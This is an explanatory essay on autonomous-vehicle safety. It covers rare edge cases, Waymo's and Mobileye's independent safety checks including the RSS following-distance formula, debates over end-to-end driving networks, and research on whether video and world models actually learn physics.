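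Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, considers a hypothetical car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and is tested for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each turns up about ten times and, with luck, the engineers fix them all. But if there are 100,000 kinds, testing reveals only about 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

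Rare events also tend to happen together. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) gives Halloween costumes and floods as examples. Every car in a fleet has the same software, so many may fail on the same day, before anyone can fix the software. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) adds that industry safety standards focus on hazards engineers have already identified.

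It is uncertain how heavy the tail is. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on one of his 2018 slides, and *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) says only that such a tail "could" defeat a process of driving, failing and fixing. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) fits a single power law to human and automated driving recorded on several continents, including rare and dangerous behaviour. A power law makes extremes far more common than a bell curve would. But this one describes how vehicles drive, not how many different kinds of hazard there are, which is what Koopman's argument depends on. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that not every rare case is difficult, even if the network has never seen it.

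### How much one fix repairs

The arithmetic assumes that each fix removes exactly one hazard. If each fix also removed 99 related hazards, a hundred fixes could clear all 10,000. Wayve's Alex Kendall expects more or less this when he says that a network has to generalise beyond its data, and it seems to me the crux of the disagreement over the tail.

Caution is one response that covers many hazards. Koopman once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and slowed down because something looked odd. He then noticed that the dog was on its hind legs, straining against a leash he couldn't see. He could respond without having met that situation before because he noticed that it was strange.

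Statistical models can detect some unusual events. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) compares a vehicle's movements with the range predicted by a generative traffic model to identify a car that suddenly cuts in or one that brakes hard during a turn. In those examples, though, the sensors had already located the vehicles. If a car mistakes a person in a yellow raincoat for a road sign, its model may detect nothing unusual. Koopman says neural networks tend to be overconfident in situations they weren't trained for.

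A fix can also fail to fully repair even the hazard it targets. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* describes violations that continued after a supposed fix and then a recall. He suspects that end-to-end training makes bad behaviour hard to remove, but he labels this as speculation. His 2020 post suggests measuring how often driving turns up a new kind of edge case. If that rate fell steadily as fleets grew, it would be some evidence that fixes generalise, although Koopman warns that a low rate doesn't mean the engineers have found everything.

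Even a very heavy tail limits only how much patching can improve a car, not how safe the car was to begin with. A car that never improved beyond one unsafe surprise per million miles would have such surprises about half as often as American drivers crash. Whether that is good enough depends on how severe the surprises are. Koopman's slides use a far stricter figure for critical mishaps, one per 100 million miles.

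### Whether people guess too

Human drivers also act on likelihoods. Davey (2017) describes a driver who watches a sports car behind her, thinks of similar situations and makes her best guess about whether it will pass. And guessing is compatible with reasoning. In the parked van example, software can choose the action with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost of an action = Σ p(outcome | action) × cost(outcome)

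If hitting a child is a million times worse than stopping for nothing, the car should brake even when the chance of hitting a child by driving on is one in 100,000. This reasoning is entirely statistical, and most people would call it judgement under uncertainty.

I don't think "statistical" and "reasoning" are opposites, and the critics have a stronger argument when they say that the probabilities themselves go wrong. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. A network that is well calibrated on familiar streets can be badly calibrated on unfamiliar ones, and the formula above will then pick the wrong action with high confidence.

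Koopman says that people cope with unfamiliar situations partly because they have "robust world models" that extrapolate beyond their experience. Developers are trying to build much the same thing, so he disagrees with them mainly about whether current training methods can produce it.

### How the forecasts have done

In 2016 Marcus said that snow, rain and New York's style of driving were likely to cause trouble. By 2023 he accepted that snow and rain were less of a problem than before. Moving to new cities has also proved possible, since Waymo had driverless cars in 15 US cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

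His parade example has held up better. On 4 July 2026 more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks, a foreseeable crowd for the holiday. Small (2026) reports in *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* that Waymo's cars blocked junctions as people tried to go home, and that at least two drove over exploding fireworks.

Cummings told Krietzberg that hallucination would be the "number one showstopper" for self-driving cars, but Waymo's fleet has still grown to nearly 4,000. She also doubted that Waymo would succeed on highways, where speed makes any mistake more serious, though she thought slower city driving suited it well. Waymo later began using freeways. According to Binkowski's *Waymo Doesn’t Do Freeways, Can’t Drive In The Rain* (2026), California's Department of Motor Vehicles took its cars off them in November 2026, and Waymo then left freeways everywhere.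 Waymo calls the withdrawal temporary. The withdrawal makes Cummings's forecast look better, but a short pause would not vindicate it.

Koopman's forecasts are harder to score. In *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), he told Congress that the technology would easily need 5 years, or perhaps 25, to mature. In his 2026 essay, he says acceptable handling of edge cases is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. He also says that trouble grows as companies expand, and the number of embarrassing incidents has risen. But that number would rise with mileage even if the cars were getting safer per mile.

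### Language models as a source of common sense

Some developers now add a language model to the driving software. Language models learn from human writing, including much about parades and fire engines, so in principle the car can use knowledge that it could not have learned from driving footage. For example, it could identify a parade and then work out, step by step, that it should wait.

In *Rethinking “driverless cars”*, Marcus argued that transformers, the network design behind language models, would not reach Level 5, which means driving anywhere a person could, because language models hallucinate and handle outliers poorly. There is still no Level 5 car, but the reason he gave has weakened. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) discusses an OpenAI model that beat human performance on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a test that takes place in unfamiliar environments. It did so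 partly by writing a compact symbolic model of how each environment worked.

Marcus has campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade and calls the result vindicating. It is also awkward for him, because a company best known for scaling up language models built the system. He says the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects plenty of problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Driving is such a task, and a car may have only a second to interpret the situation.

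Cummings argues that language models have no place in safety-critical work because they can never guarantee a correct answer. No human driver could meet that standard, and she set a lower one for self-driving cars when she told Krietzberg that they need only be "slightly better than your average human driver".

Koopman thinks machine learning is "uneven at best at faking common sense", and that companies have in effect conceded this by employing remote assistants to supply real common sense. Remote assistance works only if the car requests help when it needs it, and if an assistant is free to respond and answers correctly. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) describes an assistant in Michigan who wrongly told a car in Texas that there was no school bus with active signals in view. Cummings told Physics Today that during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025,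 Waymo's cars stopped to wait for their remote operators and gridlocked the city. If language models provide the missing common sense, cars should request help less often per mile without making more mistakes, and companies could publish both figures.

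## The case for prediction with independent safety checks

Waymo builds its cars around learned models, though it agrees with the critics that such a model can be confidently wrong. A network proposes a path, and a second system checks it for errors before the car follows it. Mobileye, an Israeli company that sells driver-assistance systems to carmakers, published a mathematical version of such a check in 2017. The technical chief of Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, has made a related argument for software whose failures engineers can trace to a particular part.

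Checking a path can be much easier than choosing one. The software needs only positions, sizes and speeds to check whether a proposed path hits the parked van, but to choose a good path past it, the software has to weigh the chance that a child will appear against the patience of the driver behind. A check adds a lot of safety if its mistakes are unrelated to the network's. Suppose a network proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 hours, and the check misses one dangerous path in 1,000. A dangerous path then gets through about once in 10 million hours. The check adds much less if the same fog causes both to make mistakes.

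### How Waymo divides the work

Waymo described its design in December 2025 and added details in ten lessons published the following August. Its large network, which it calls a foundation model, takes in sensor data through two components. A "sensor fusion encoder" combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and quickly produces a list of objects, along with other learned features. A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets camera images more slowly but with much broader knowledge. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle with a clear lane beside it. The lane is passable based on geometry alone, but the vision-language model can send a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. Both components feed a decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car.

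Waymo calls this "thinking fast and slow". The fast component handles moment-to-moment control because, according to Waymo's ten lessons, language models are too slow for that and poor at spatial reasoning. The language model would therefore be of little use in the second after the ball rolls out. It could help more when a police officer is directing traffic by hand and the car has time to interpret the signals.

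Detailed maps give the car information about a street before its sensors detect it. Waymo calls them a "prior" and compares them to memory. The onboard computer can then focus on what has changed, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. Waymo treats the map as one input among several, so fresh sensor data can in principle outweigh an outdated map.

The components pass each other learned features, which are long lists of numbers with no fixed meaning, and software can't easily check a path against them. But Waymo also makes the network produce descriptions that people and ordinary code can read, including objects, their properties and a graph of the road. These descriptions make a check practical because software can test whether a path would hit, for example, a van of known size at a known position.

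The validation layer does this for every path the network proposes, and Waymo describes it as a "hard backstop" against any path that breaks a physical or legal limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls the layer independent, but its descriptions leave some doubt about how independent it is. The layer is "AI-based" and draws on reinforcement learning and on reasoning techniques inspired by generative AI, so it is more than a short list of rules an engineer could read through. According to the December 2025 description, the decoder that generates the paths also generates "signals for trajectory validation". Waymo doesn't explain what these signals contain. If they include the list of objects, a child missing from the list would also be missing from the check. Waymo also gives no figure for how often the layer rejects a path.

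Another learned model, the Critic, searches records of real and simulated drives for bad driving, from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking. When it finds a problem, Waymo generates a better response to the same situation, trains the driving software on it and tests the result in simulation, where the Critic checks the fix. Waymo puts the new version on the road only after a safety review. Without a good critic, Waymo says, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". However, Waymo adapts the driving software, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model, so all three could mishandle a kind of scene that this model represents badly.

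### The verdict on pure end-to-end systems

Waymo tried pure end-to-end systems and rejected them. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice-president for onboard software, told Axios that part of the reason was that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and a car can't "hit refresh" after a mistake as a chatbot user can. In the ten lessons, he adds that when a single network turns pixels into steering commands, it is hard to understand how it reaches its decisions.

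Waymo has more driverless experience than its American rivals, and it had some reason to want the simpler design to work, since one network would save a lot of engineering. But it has published no comparison, so outsiders don't know what the safety bar was, which end-to-end systems Waymo tested or how far short they fell. Thirumalai said the company published its lessons to counter the idea that AI offers a shortcut to safe self-driving. Axios also called the post "a flex" and noted Waymo's commercial interest in such standards. Waymo's crash record can't settle the matter either, because its cars also differ from rivals' in their sensors, maps and service areas.

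Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023), executives at Mobileye, which also competes with Tesla, made a similar case earlier. They argued in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?* that a single end-to-end network was neither necessary nor sufficient. In their example, which is much like the parked van, a car on a residential road lined with parked vehicles is safer if it drives slowly, in case a child runs out, but if it drives too slowly it is useless and holds up everyone else. They think society should decide on this trade-off through regulation, which requires a system whose trade-offs regulators can see and set. They also called end-to-end networks "an engineering nightmare", because fixing one mistake can make the network worse at something else.

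Their prediction about reliability now looks less accurate. They thought an end-to-end system might run for a few hours between failures, and estimated roughly one hour for Tesla's, based on a live demonstration by Elon Musk. In July 2026 Tesla reported more than 380,000 miles without a human supervisor or a "notable" incident, according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026). At 30 miles an hour, that is over 12,000 hours. But the distance is less than 0.2% of Waymo's driverless total, and an average American driver, who crashes once every 535,000 miles, would have about an even chance of driving that far without a crash.

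### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye's mathematical check is called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving and want machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and Waymo has driven less than 1% of that, at 200 million. Engineers would also have to start again whenever they changed the planning software. The researchers therefore looked for a property that engineers could prove in advance.

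No car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with traffic on every side, can do nothing to stop the others from hitting it. RSS promises only that the car will never cause a crash and will allow for other people's reasonable mistakes. It turns the legal duty of care into five rules:

1. Don't hit anyone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
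3. Treat right of way as something others give, not something to take.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

RSS's first rule sets a limit on how hard the car ahead can reasonably be expected to brake, and requires a gap long enough even if it brakes that hard. Unlike a world model, RSS doesn't estimate how likely the car ahead is to brake hard.

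Call the speed of the following car v_r and the speed of the lead car v_f. In the worst case, the lead car suddenly brakes as hard as the limit allows, b_max, and travels v_f²/(2b_max) before it stops. The following car takes a response time ρ to react. It might be accelerating at up to a during that time, so it covers v_rρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_min, which takes a further (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min). The gap has to cover the difference between the two cars' stopping distances:

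d_min = v_rρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. Comparing the stopping points is enough because the following car brakes more gently than the lead car. Once their speeds are equal, the lead car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

Suppose both cars are doing 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. The response time is 0.5 seconds, the following car might accelerate at 3 m/s² and will then brake at 4 m/s² or more, and the lead car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². During the response time, the following car covers 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 m/s. It needs another 57.8 metres to stop, for a total of 68.2 metres. The lead car stops in 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore about 43 metres, or a little over two seconds of driving at 20 m/s.

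If the gap falls below this length, the car must start braking at 4 m/s² or more by the end of its response time, and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car obeying this rule never hits the car in front. The car starts at a safe distance, and each time the distance becomes unsafe, the required braking either makes it safe again or stops the car without a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised the model in KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving systems, and proved the absence of collisions for driving along a lane. The method also needs little computation, because the software can calculate a separate limit for each nearby vehicle and obey the strictest.

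The same formula roughly shows what the fourth rule requires at the parked van. At 30 km/h, with the same braking and response time, a car needs about 17 metres to stop. If it is closer than that, it might not stop before reaching a child who steps out from behind the van, so it should already have slowed down, even if the predicted probability of a child being there is tiny. How much it should slow depends on the assumed limit for how fast a hidden child might reasonably run, which someone also has to choose.

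### Where a check can fail

The proof holds only if other people stay within the limits. If the lead car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, a car following at 43 metres could hit it at about 23 km/h. Engineers can choose more cautious limits, but changing any one of them changes the required gap a lot.

| Change to the example | Safe gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| Lead car may brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m |
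| Lead car may stop instantly | 68 m |
| Response takes 1.5 seconds | 83 m |
| Following car will brake at 8 m/s² or more | 14 m |

No calculation can determine which row is right. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the limits, with different values for wet or icy roads. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving "fundamentally *social*" because it depends on what a particular society accepts. The right limits may therefore differ between cities.

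Strict limits can also make a car drive too cautiously. In dense traffic, other drivers will move into a 43-metre gap. Each time one does, the car has to drop back to restore the gap, which makes room for the next. Mobileye's team knew about this problem and made usefulness a requirement. For example, they reject a rule that a car may change lanes only when nobody else has to adjust, because in most societies such a car would block traffic. A check that rejects a path also needs a safer alternative, and stopping is not always safer, especially on a freeway.

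A more serious weakness is that the check depends on accurate perception. A formula for stopping distance cannot protect a pedestrian the sensors have missed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing separately and propose that at least two independent subsystems be able to detect every object. If each misses an object once in 30,000 hours, and the misses are unrelated, both miss it together about once in 900 million hours. But if even one miss in a hundred has a cause that affects both, such as thick fog, they fail together at least once in 3 million hours, about 300 times as often. This is one reason Waymo uses radar, which works through fog, heavy rain and dust that obscure the cameras. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) cites later work by other researchers that extends RSS to allow for uncertain perception.

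A check can also enforce only the rules it contains. The way past a stopped school bus may be clear, so a collision check would allow the car to pass. A traffic-law check would forbid it, but only if the car had recognised the bus and its signals. Waymo has had to issue recalls despite its safeguards, and its cars still meet situations they have "no script to handle", as The Star put it.

### Finding out which part failed

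Engineers can learn only that a path was bad from even a good check, but Lou Tiancheng, Pony.ai's founder and technical chief, also wants to know why it was bad. In *Why world models must do more than simulate*, Lou gives the example of a left turn across oncoming traffic. The car has to judge whether an approaching driver will slow down and how that driver will respond once the car begins to move.

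Lou distinguishes four possible explanations for a turn that forces the other driver to brake hard. The car may have perceived the scene incorrectly, perhaps by underestimating the other car's speed, in which case engineers should improve perception. It may have formed the wrong intention, deciding to go when it should have waited, in which case they should rework the policy. It may have made the right decision but carried it out badly, for instance by turning too slowly, which is a control problem. Or it may have expected the other driver to yield when most drivers wouldn't, which would be a fault in the model of how traffic responds. Training the policy for longer in the same simulator could make that fault worse. Lou says that if engineers can't tell these explanations apart, they can keep adding data while learning very little about what needs fixing.

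Lou thinks a more capable end-to-end system would benefit even more from training in an accurate world model, provided that engineers can find the world model's errors. He doesn't conclude that developers should return to separate modules. He also warns that a world model trained only on human driving shows how people respond to other people. They may respond differently to a robotaxi, and developers can learn this only by putting robotaxis on the road. Lou's article presents an argument but no measurements, and Pony.ai has a commercial interest in that argument, but the four explanations require different repairs whichever architecture a company uses.

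### The reply from end-to-end developers

Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy thinks that dividing the software up loses information. In his February 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, he describes a car approaching a large puddle. Under one rule it should avoid puddles, and under another it should stay out of the oncoming lane. The right choice depends on whether anything is coming and whether the car can see far enough to know, so he says the software has to consider the whole scene instead of applying independent rules. In another example, a car waits for chickens to cross the road, including one straggler. He thinks it would be absurd to write a "chicken leg detector" to work out which way they mean to go.

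These are good arguments against using rules to choose what the car does. They are weaker against a system like Waymo's, in which the network chooses and the rules can only veto its choice. The network could weigh the puddle against the oncoming lane with the subtlety Tesla wants, and the check would block the chosen path only if it risked a collision or broke a traffic law. Traffic law is the harder case, because a sensible driver sometimes crosses a solid line to get around an obstruction, and a check without that exception would leave the car stuck.

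Elluswamy also disputes that an end-to-end network has to be a black box. In a second talk with the same title in June 2026, Elluswamy said that Tesla's network can produce other outputs besides steering and acceleration, such as the positions of vehicles, a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene or an explanation in words. If a car parks too close to another one, engineers can check the reconstruction to see whether the network misjudged the shape of the space. This provides some of the diagnosis that Lou wants. But debugging outputs don't stop the car from doing something dangerous, and they may not reveal the real reason for an action, since a network can locate a vehicle correctly and still brake because of something else. Elluswamy acknowledged in February that networks can learn "all kinds of spurious correlations".

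Tesla's cars do contain one kind of check. Each car has two main chips that run copies of the network, compare results, and can take over from each other. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in its cars, where two halves of a computer normally share the work. This is valuable if a chip breaks, but it offers little protection against a bad decision, because two copies of a network given the same data tend to make the same mistake.

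Wayve's complaint that rules fail in unforeseen situations is a fair criticism of rules written for particular scenarios. It applies less to a stopping-distance rule, which works the same way for a kangaroo as for a van, as long as the car detects the animal and judges its distance correctly.

According to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), Wayve's driving engine produces a "safety map" of the traffic around the car and uses it to identify safe paths. If the same network produces both the map and the driving decisions, the two could share blind spots, much as Waymo's check and decoder might. Wayve's London rides have a human supervisor, so the company hasn't yet shown how well the approach works without one.

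Outside experts quoted by Claims Journal side with neither Waymo nor Wayve. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, expects end-to-end systems to be quicker to develop but wouldn't call either technology safer. Koopman said that Wayve's method was one way to handle unusual situations and that others might also work. Nissan plans to put Wayve's software in its Elgrand people carrier in Japan by March 2028. Its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, calls the system the "most advanced" but says it is "difficult to peer into it and ...", and his team is still assessing it.

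## Does predicting video mean knowing physics?

Eiichi Akashi complained that it is hard to see how Wayve's software makes decisions, and the same complaint applies to world models. Suppose a learned simulator shows a car braking on a wet street and stopping within a believable distance. The network may have learned how speed and grip determine stopping distance, or it may have blended similar clips from its training data. Both would produce much the same video on ordinary streets. The videos would differ at speeds or on surfaces missing from the training data, which is often where developers most want a simulator.

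Supporters of learned simulators think a network has to learn physics to predict video well. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) explains the sceptics' reply that a network can produce realistic video just by reproducing common patterns.

### Inside and outside the training range

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, tested whether models that predict video learn physics, using a simulation simple enough to measure exactly. Their simulator made clips of coloured balls that rolled at a constant speed, collided or fell under gravity. They trained diffusion models from scratch on these clips, gave each model the first three frames of a new clip, and compared the balls' speeds in the frames it generated with the correct speeds.

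The videos were almost perfect inside the training range. For a rolling ball, the average speed error fell from 0.022 with a small model and 30,000 clips to 0.012 with a larger model and 3 million clips. Even a correct video gave an error of 0.010 because of how the researchers measured speed. The larger model's error was 0.427, about 35 times as large, when the ball's size or speed was outside the training range. More data didn't reliably help there, since a mid-sized model's error went from 0.433 to 0.328 and back up to 0.358 as its training data grew a hundredfold.

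According to the project's web page, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, the models seemed to match new clips to similar training clips instead of applying a physical law. In one experiment, every training ball moved either slowly (1.0 to 1.25 units) or fast (3.75 to 4.0). Given a ball with a speed in between, the model tended to shift it towards one of the familiar speeds. In another, the training clips showed only fast balls, moving in both directions. When the model continued a clip of a slow ball, the ball sometimes reversed direction just after the supplied frames, probably because the nearest match was a clip of a ball going the other way. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model turned a blue ball into a blue square. The models matched clips by colour first, then size, then speed and finally shape. That order is poorly suited to traffic, where speed matters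 far more than colour.

The models did much better at filling gaps in the data than at going beyond it. They predicted motion correctly across narrower gaps in speed, and they predicted collisions well even across a large gap, as long as training examples surrounded it. They could also combine familiar objects in new ways. In a harder set of clips, each scene contained four of eight types of object, such as balls, bars and jars. When the model had trained on six combinations, people judged 67% of its clips of new combinations physically implausible, compared with 10% when it had trained on 60. The amount of training video also grew with the number of combinations, but the researchers attributed the improvement mainly to variety.

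This gives some support to Alex Kendall's hope that a world model can combine a cone seen in London with low sun seen in Tokyo. A large fleet's recordings also include examples on either side of almost every ordinary combination of speed and distance, so most driving only requires the model to interpolate. A skid at 100 km/h on black ice would require it to extrapolate beyond them. But the models tested had at most 456 million parameters and dealt only with flat shapes, so their failures don't show how a model with 15 billion parameters would handle the skid.

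### Realistic video and correct physics

Motamed and colleagues tested much larger commercial models on real objects. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, consists of 66 physical experiments, each filmed twice from three angles. A model receives the first three seconds of a clip, or only the last frame of those three seconds, and generates the next five seconds. In one experiment, a rubber duck interrupts a row of dominoes, so only the dominoes on one side of it should fall. The score measures how closely the generated video matches the real one in where, when and how much movement occurs, and in its pixels. A score of 100 means the generated video matches the first take as closely as the second take does.

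The best of the eight model versions tested scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored 10.0, although its videos were the most realistic. When the researchers asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to pick the generated clip from a pair, it correctly identified Sora's clips 55.6% of the time, little better than guessing. Runway Gen 3 was given a scene in which a burning match was about to go into a glass of water. It added a candle that had not been in the scene, and the match lit it.

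Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy, but they tested only eight models, too few to rule one out. Sora also lost points for cutting to new camera angles, which is a failure to follow instructions rather than a physics error. The candle video is more persuasive because every frame looked good but the sequence was physically impossible.

In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the benchmark's 198 test clips and found unclear written descriptions for 69 of them and irrelevant movement in 59. After correcting these problems and revising the score, they tested six newer models, which scored between 25.3 and 34.8. NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano, part of a family of world models built for machines that act in the physical world, scored 29.1. The revised scores aren't comparable with the old ones, but the researchers also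 ran the original test, on which the best of the six scored 35.4. All six start from a single frame, and the best single-frame model in the 2025 study scored 22.8, so progress has been modest.

The record on the original test is much higher, at 62.6. That method uses a second model, which predicts abstract features instead of pixels, to steer the video generator. Sora 2 scored 42.8 in a single run in October 2025 but averaged 12.7 in April 2026 with the same prompts, so a result for a model that a company hosts may not last.

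Training aimed at physics also helps. *PhysRVG* (2026) describes a video model trained by reinforcement learning with physics-based feedback. The model generated scenes with several objects and collisions, going beyond the simple pendulums in its training data. KineMask, the method in *Learning to Generate Rigid Body Interactions with Video Diffusion Models* (2025), generated collisions in which an object's final position correctly varied with mass. Collisions were still a research problem in late 2026. *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) examines chains of collisions among five balls, where each impact depends on the one before, as in a motorway pile-up. *The Latent Clock* (2026) examines ways to predict and repair failed collisions in generated video.

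Text prompts make it harder to tell whether a video model has learned physics. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a generated apple may fall because the model has learned the scene's dynamics, or simply because the prompt asked for a falling apple. Likewise, if an engineer prompts a driving simulator to show a car skidding on ice, the skid is poor evidence that the model has learned anything about grip.

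### Accurate steps without the right structure

A network can predict almost every step correctly and still not learn the structure that connects the steps. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using routes through Manhattan based on data from real taxi rides. Each route listed a starting point, a destination and then the compass directions between them. The networks learned to predict the next direction without being given a map. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were legal, and a network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time on trips that were not in its training data.

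The researchers then tested whether the networks treated two routes to the same intersection as equivalent. If the destination ahead is also the same, both routes should allow exactly the same continuations. The three main networks scored 0.05, 0.10 and 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers reconstructed a map from routes generated by the best of the three, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

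This mattered when the researchers added detours. At some steps, they replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one and let the network continue from there. The table shows the share of trips that stayed on real streets.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with varied street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
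| Random wandering | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues use a version of the game Connect 4 to explain how next-step accuracy can mislead. Their board has seven columns and 1,000 rows, and players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are hardly ever full. Traffic is similar because most vehicles, most of the time, keep doing what they were doing a moment ago. A model could predict nearly all of that correctly and still have learned little about what happens when a vehicle can't continue as it was.

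Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found that the network trained on random wandering had a good map after all. From its internal activity, they could read the taxi's current position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. When they edited that activity to encode a different intersection, the network's next move was correct for the new position in 93% of 200 test scenes. So the network was using its map, and it made illegal turns because it lost track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections in a small internal space, where their signals interfere, especially late in a long trip that is still far from its destination, a situation that was very rare in training. When the researchers strengthened the correct position signal, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

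Beckmann and colleagues therefore overturn part of the earlier conclusion, but the two networks trained on shortest routes did have poor maps, with only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections readable to the same standard. The wandering network also trained on about 3 times as many trips as one of them and 31 times as many as the other, so variety may not fully explain its better map. Even so, driving models may have the same problem, since recordings of competent drivers look more like shortest routes than like random wandering.

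The same question arises with physical laws. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used Newton's laws to simulate planets orbiting stars and trained a network to predict their positions. It did so accurately, even for solar systems it had not seen. They then gave it a small set of examples of the gravitational force on a planet and trained it to predict the force elsewhere. The reasoning was that what a learner concludes from a few examples reveals what it already assumes. A network that had picked up Newton's law would need very few, because the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them:

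F = G m₁m₂ / r²

The network's predicted forces were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, the result made no physical sense and differed between sets of solar systems. The network's achievement was roughly comparable to that of the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who described planetary orbits as ellipses before anyone could explain them. It was arguably weaker, because Kepler's ellipses applied to every planet.

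In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to the network's design. The original network split each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own code, but the codes didn't indicate which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues entered positions as ordinary numbers and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors did less damage later. Their network then learned Kepler's ellipses. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it learned to represent Newtonian forces. This fits the physics because over short intervals the next position depends only on the current one and the one before it, whereas fitting an ellipse requires a long stretch of orbit.

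So training on prediction can produce the right law, at least in a simple case, if the model's design favours it. But the researchers knew in advance which law they wanted, and their last change would work badly in a car, because a driving model with a very short memory would forget a cyclist who disappeared behind a bus five seconds ago.

### Small objects in a large image

A network learns whatever reduces its training error, so the way developers measure that error also affects what it learns. The simplest measure for video is the mean squared error over all n pixels, which Physics-IQ includes as one part of its score:

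error = (1/n) Σ (real pixel − generated pixel)²

Suppose a child is standing 30 metres ahead of the car. In a wide-angle image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a child 1.1 metres tall might cover about 37 by 12 pixels, or 0.02% of the picture. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the child differs from the background by 0.5, leaving the child out adds about 0.00005 to the mean squared error. Making the whole picture too bright by 0.02, which few people would notice, adds 0.0004, about eight times as much. Training on this error would therefore reward the network more for correcting the brightness than for including the child. A ball that rolled out ahead of the child would be only about seven pixels across at that distance, and leaving it out would add even less.

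Uncertainty causes a further problem. If a child runs out from behind the van in one case out of ten, the single picture with the lowest expected squared error is an average of the possible futures, which shows the child at one-tenth opacity. Diffusion models avoid this by generating one possible future at a time, so the child should appear in about one clip in ten. But if the child appears in only one clip in a hundred, the average error barely changes.

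Many current models measure error on a compressed version of the video instead of on the pixels. They still average the error, and the compression may already have removed a small object such as a ball. Developers can give people and vehicles extra weight in the error, but this helps only with objects they think to list, so they would have to include balls as well as children.

Video sometimes lacks the detail needed to predict what happens next. Kang and colleagues' models made mistakes when a ball was almost exactly as wide as the gap it was approaching, because the image was too coarse to show whether it would fit.

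### Predicting abstract states instead

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks pixels are the wrong thing to predict. Nobody can predict how the leaves on a roadside tree will move, and no driver needs to, but a network that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on them. As *World Models* describes his proposal, a world model should estimate what the agent can't observe about the present and predict plausible future states for each sequence of actions the agent might take. A planner can then compare those states without generating any video.

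LeCun's design for this is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder E, turns the current video x into a list of abstract features. A second encoder E′ does the same for the later video y, and a predictor P tries to get from the first list to the second, taking the action a into account where there is one:

error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E′(y)‖²

No term in this formula refers to pixels, so the encoders can omit the leaves. They can also produce the same list for every scene, which would make the predictions perfect but useless, so developers have to add something to the training to prevent this.

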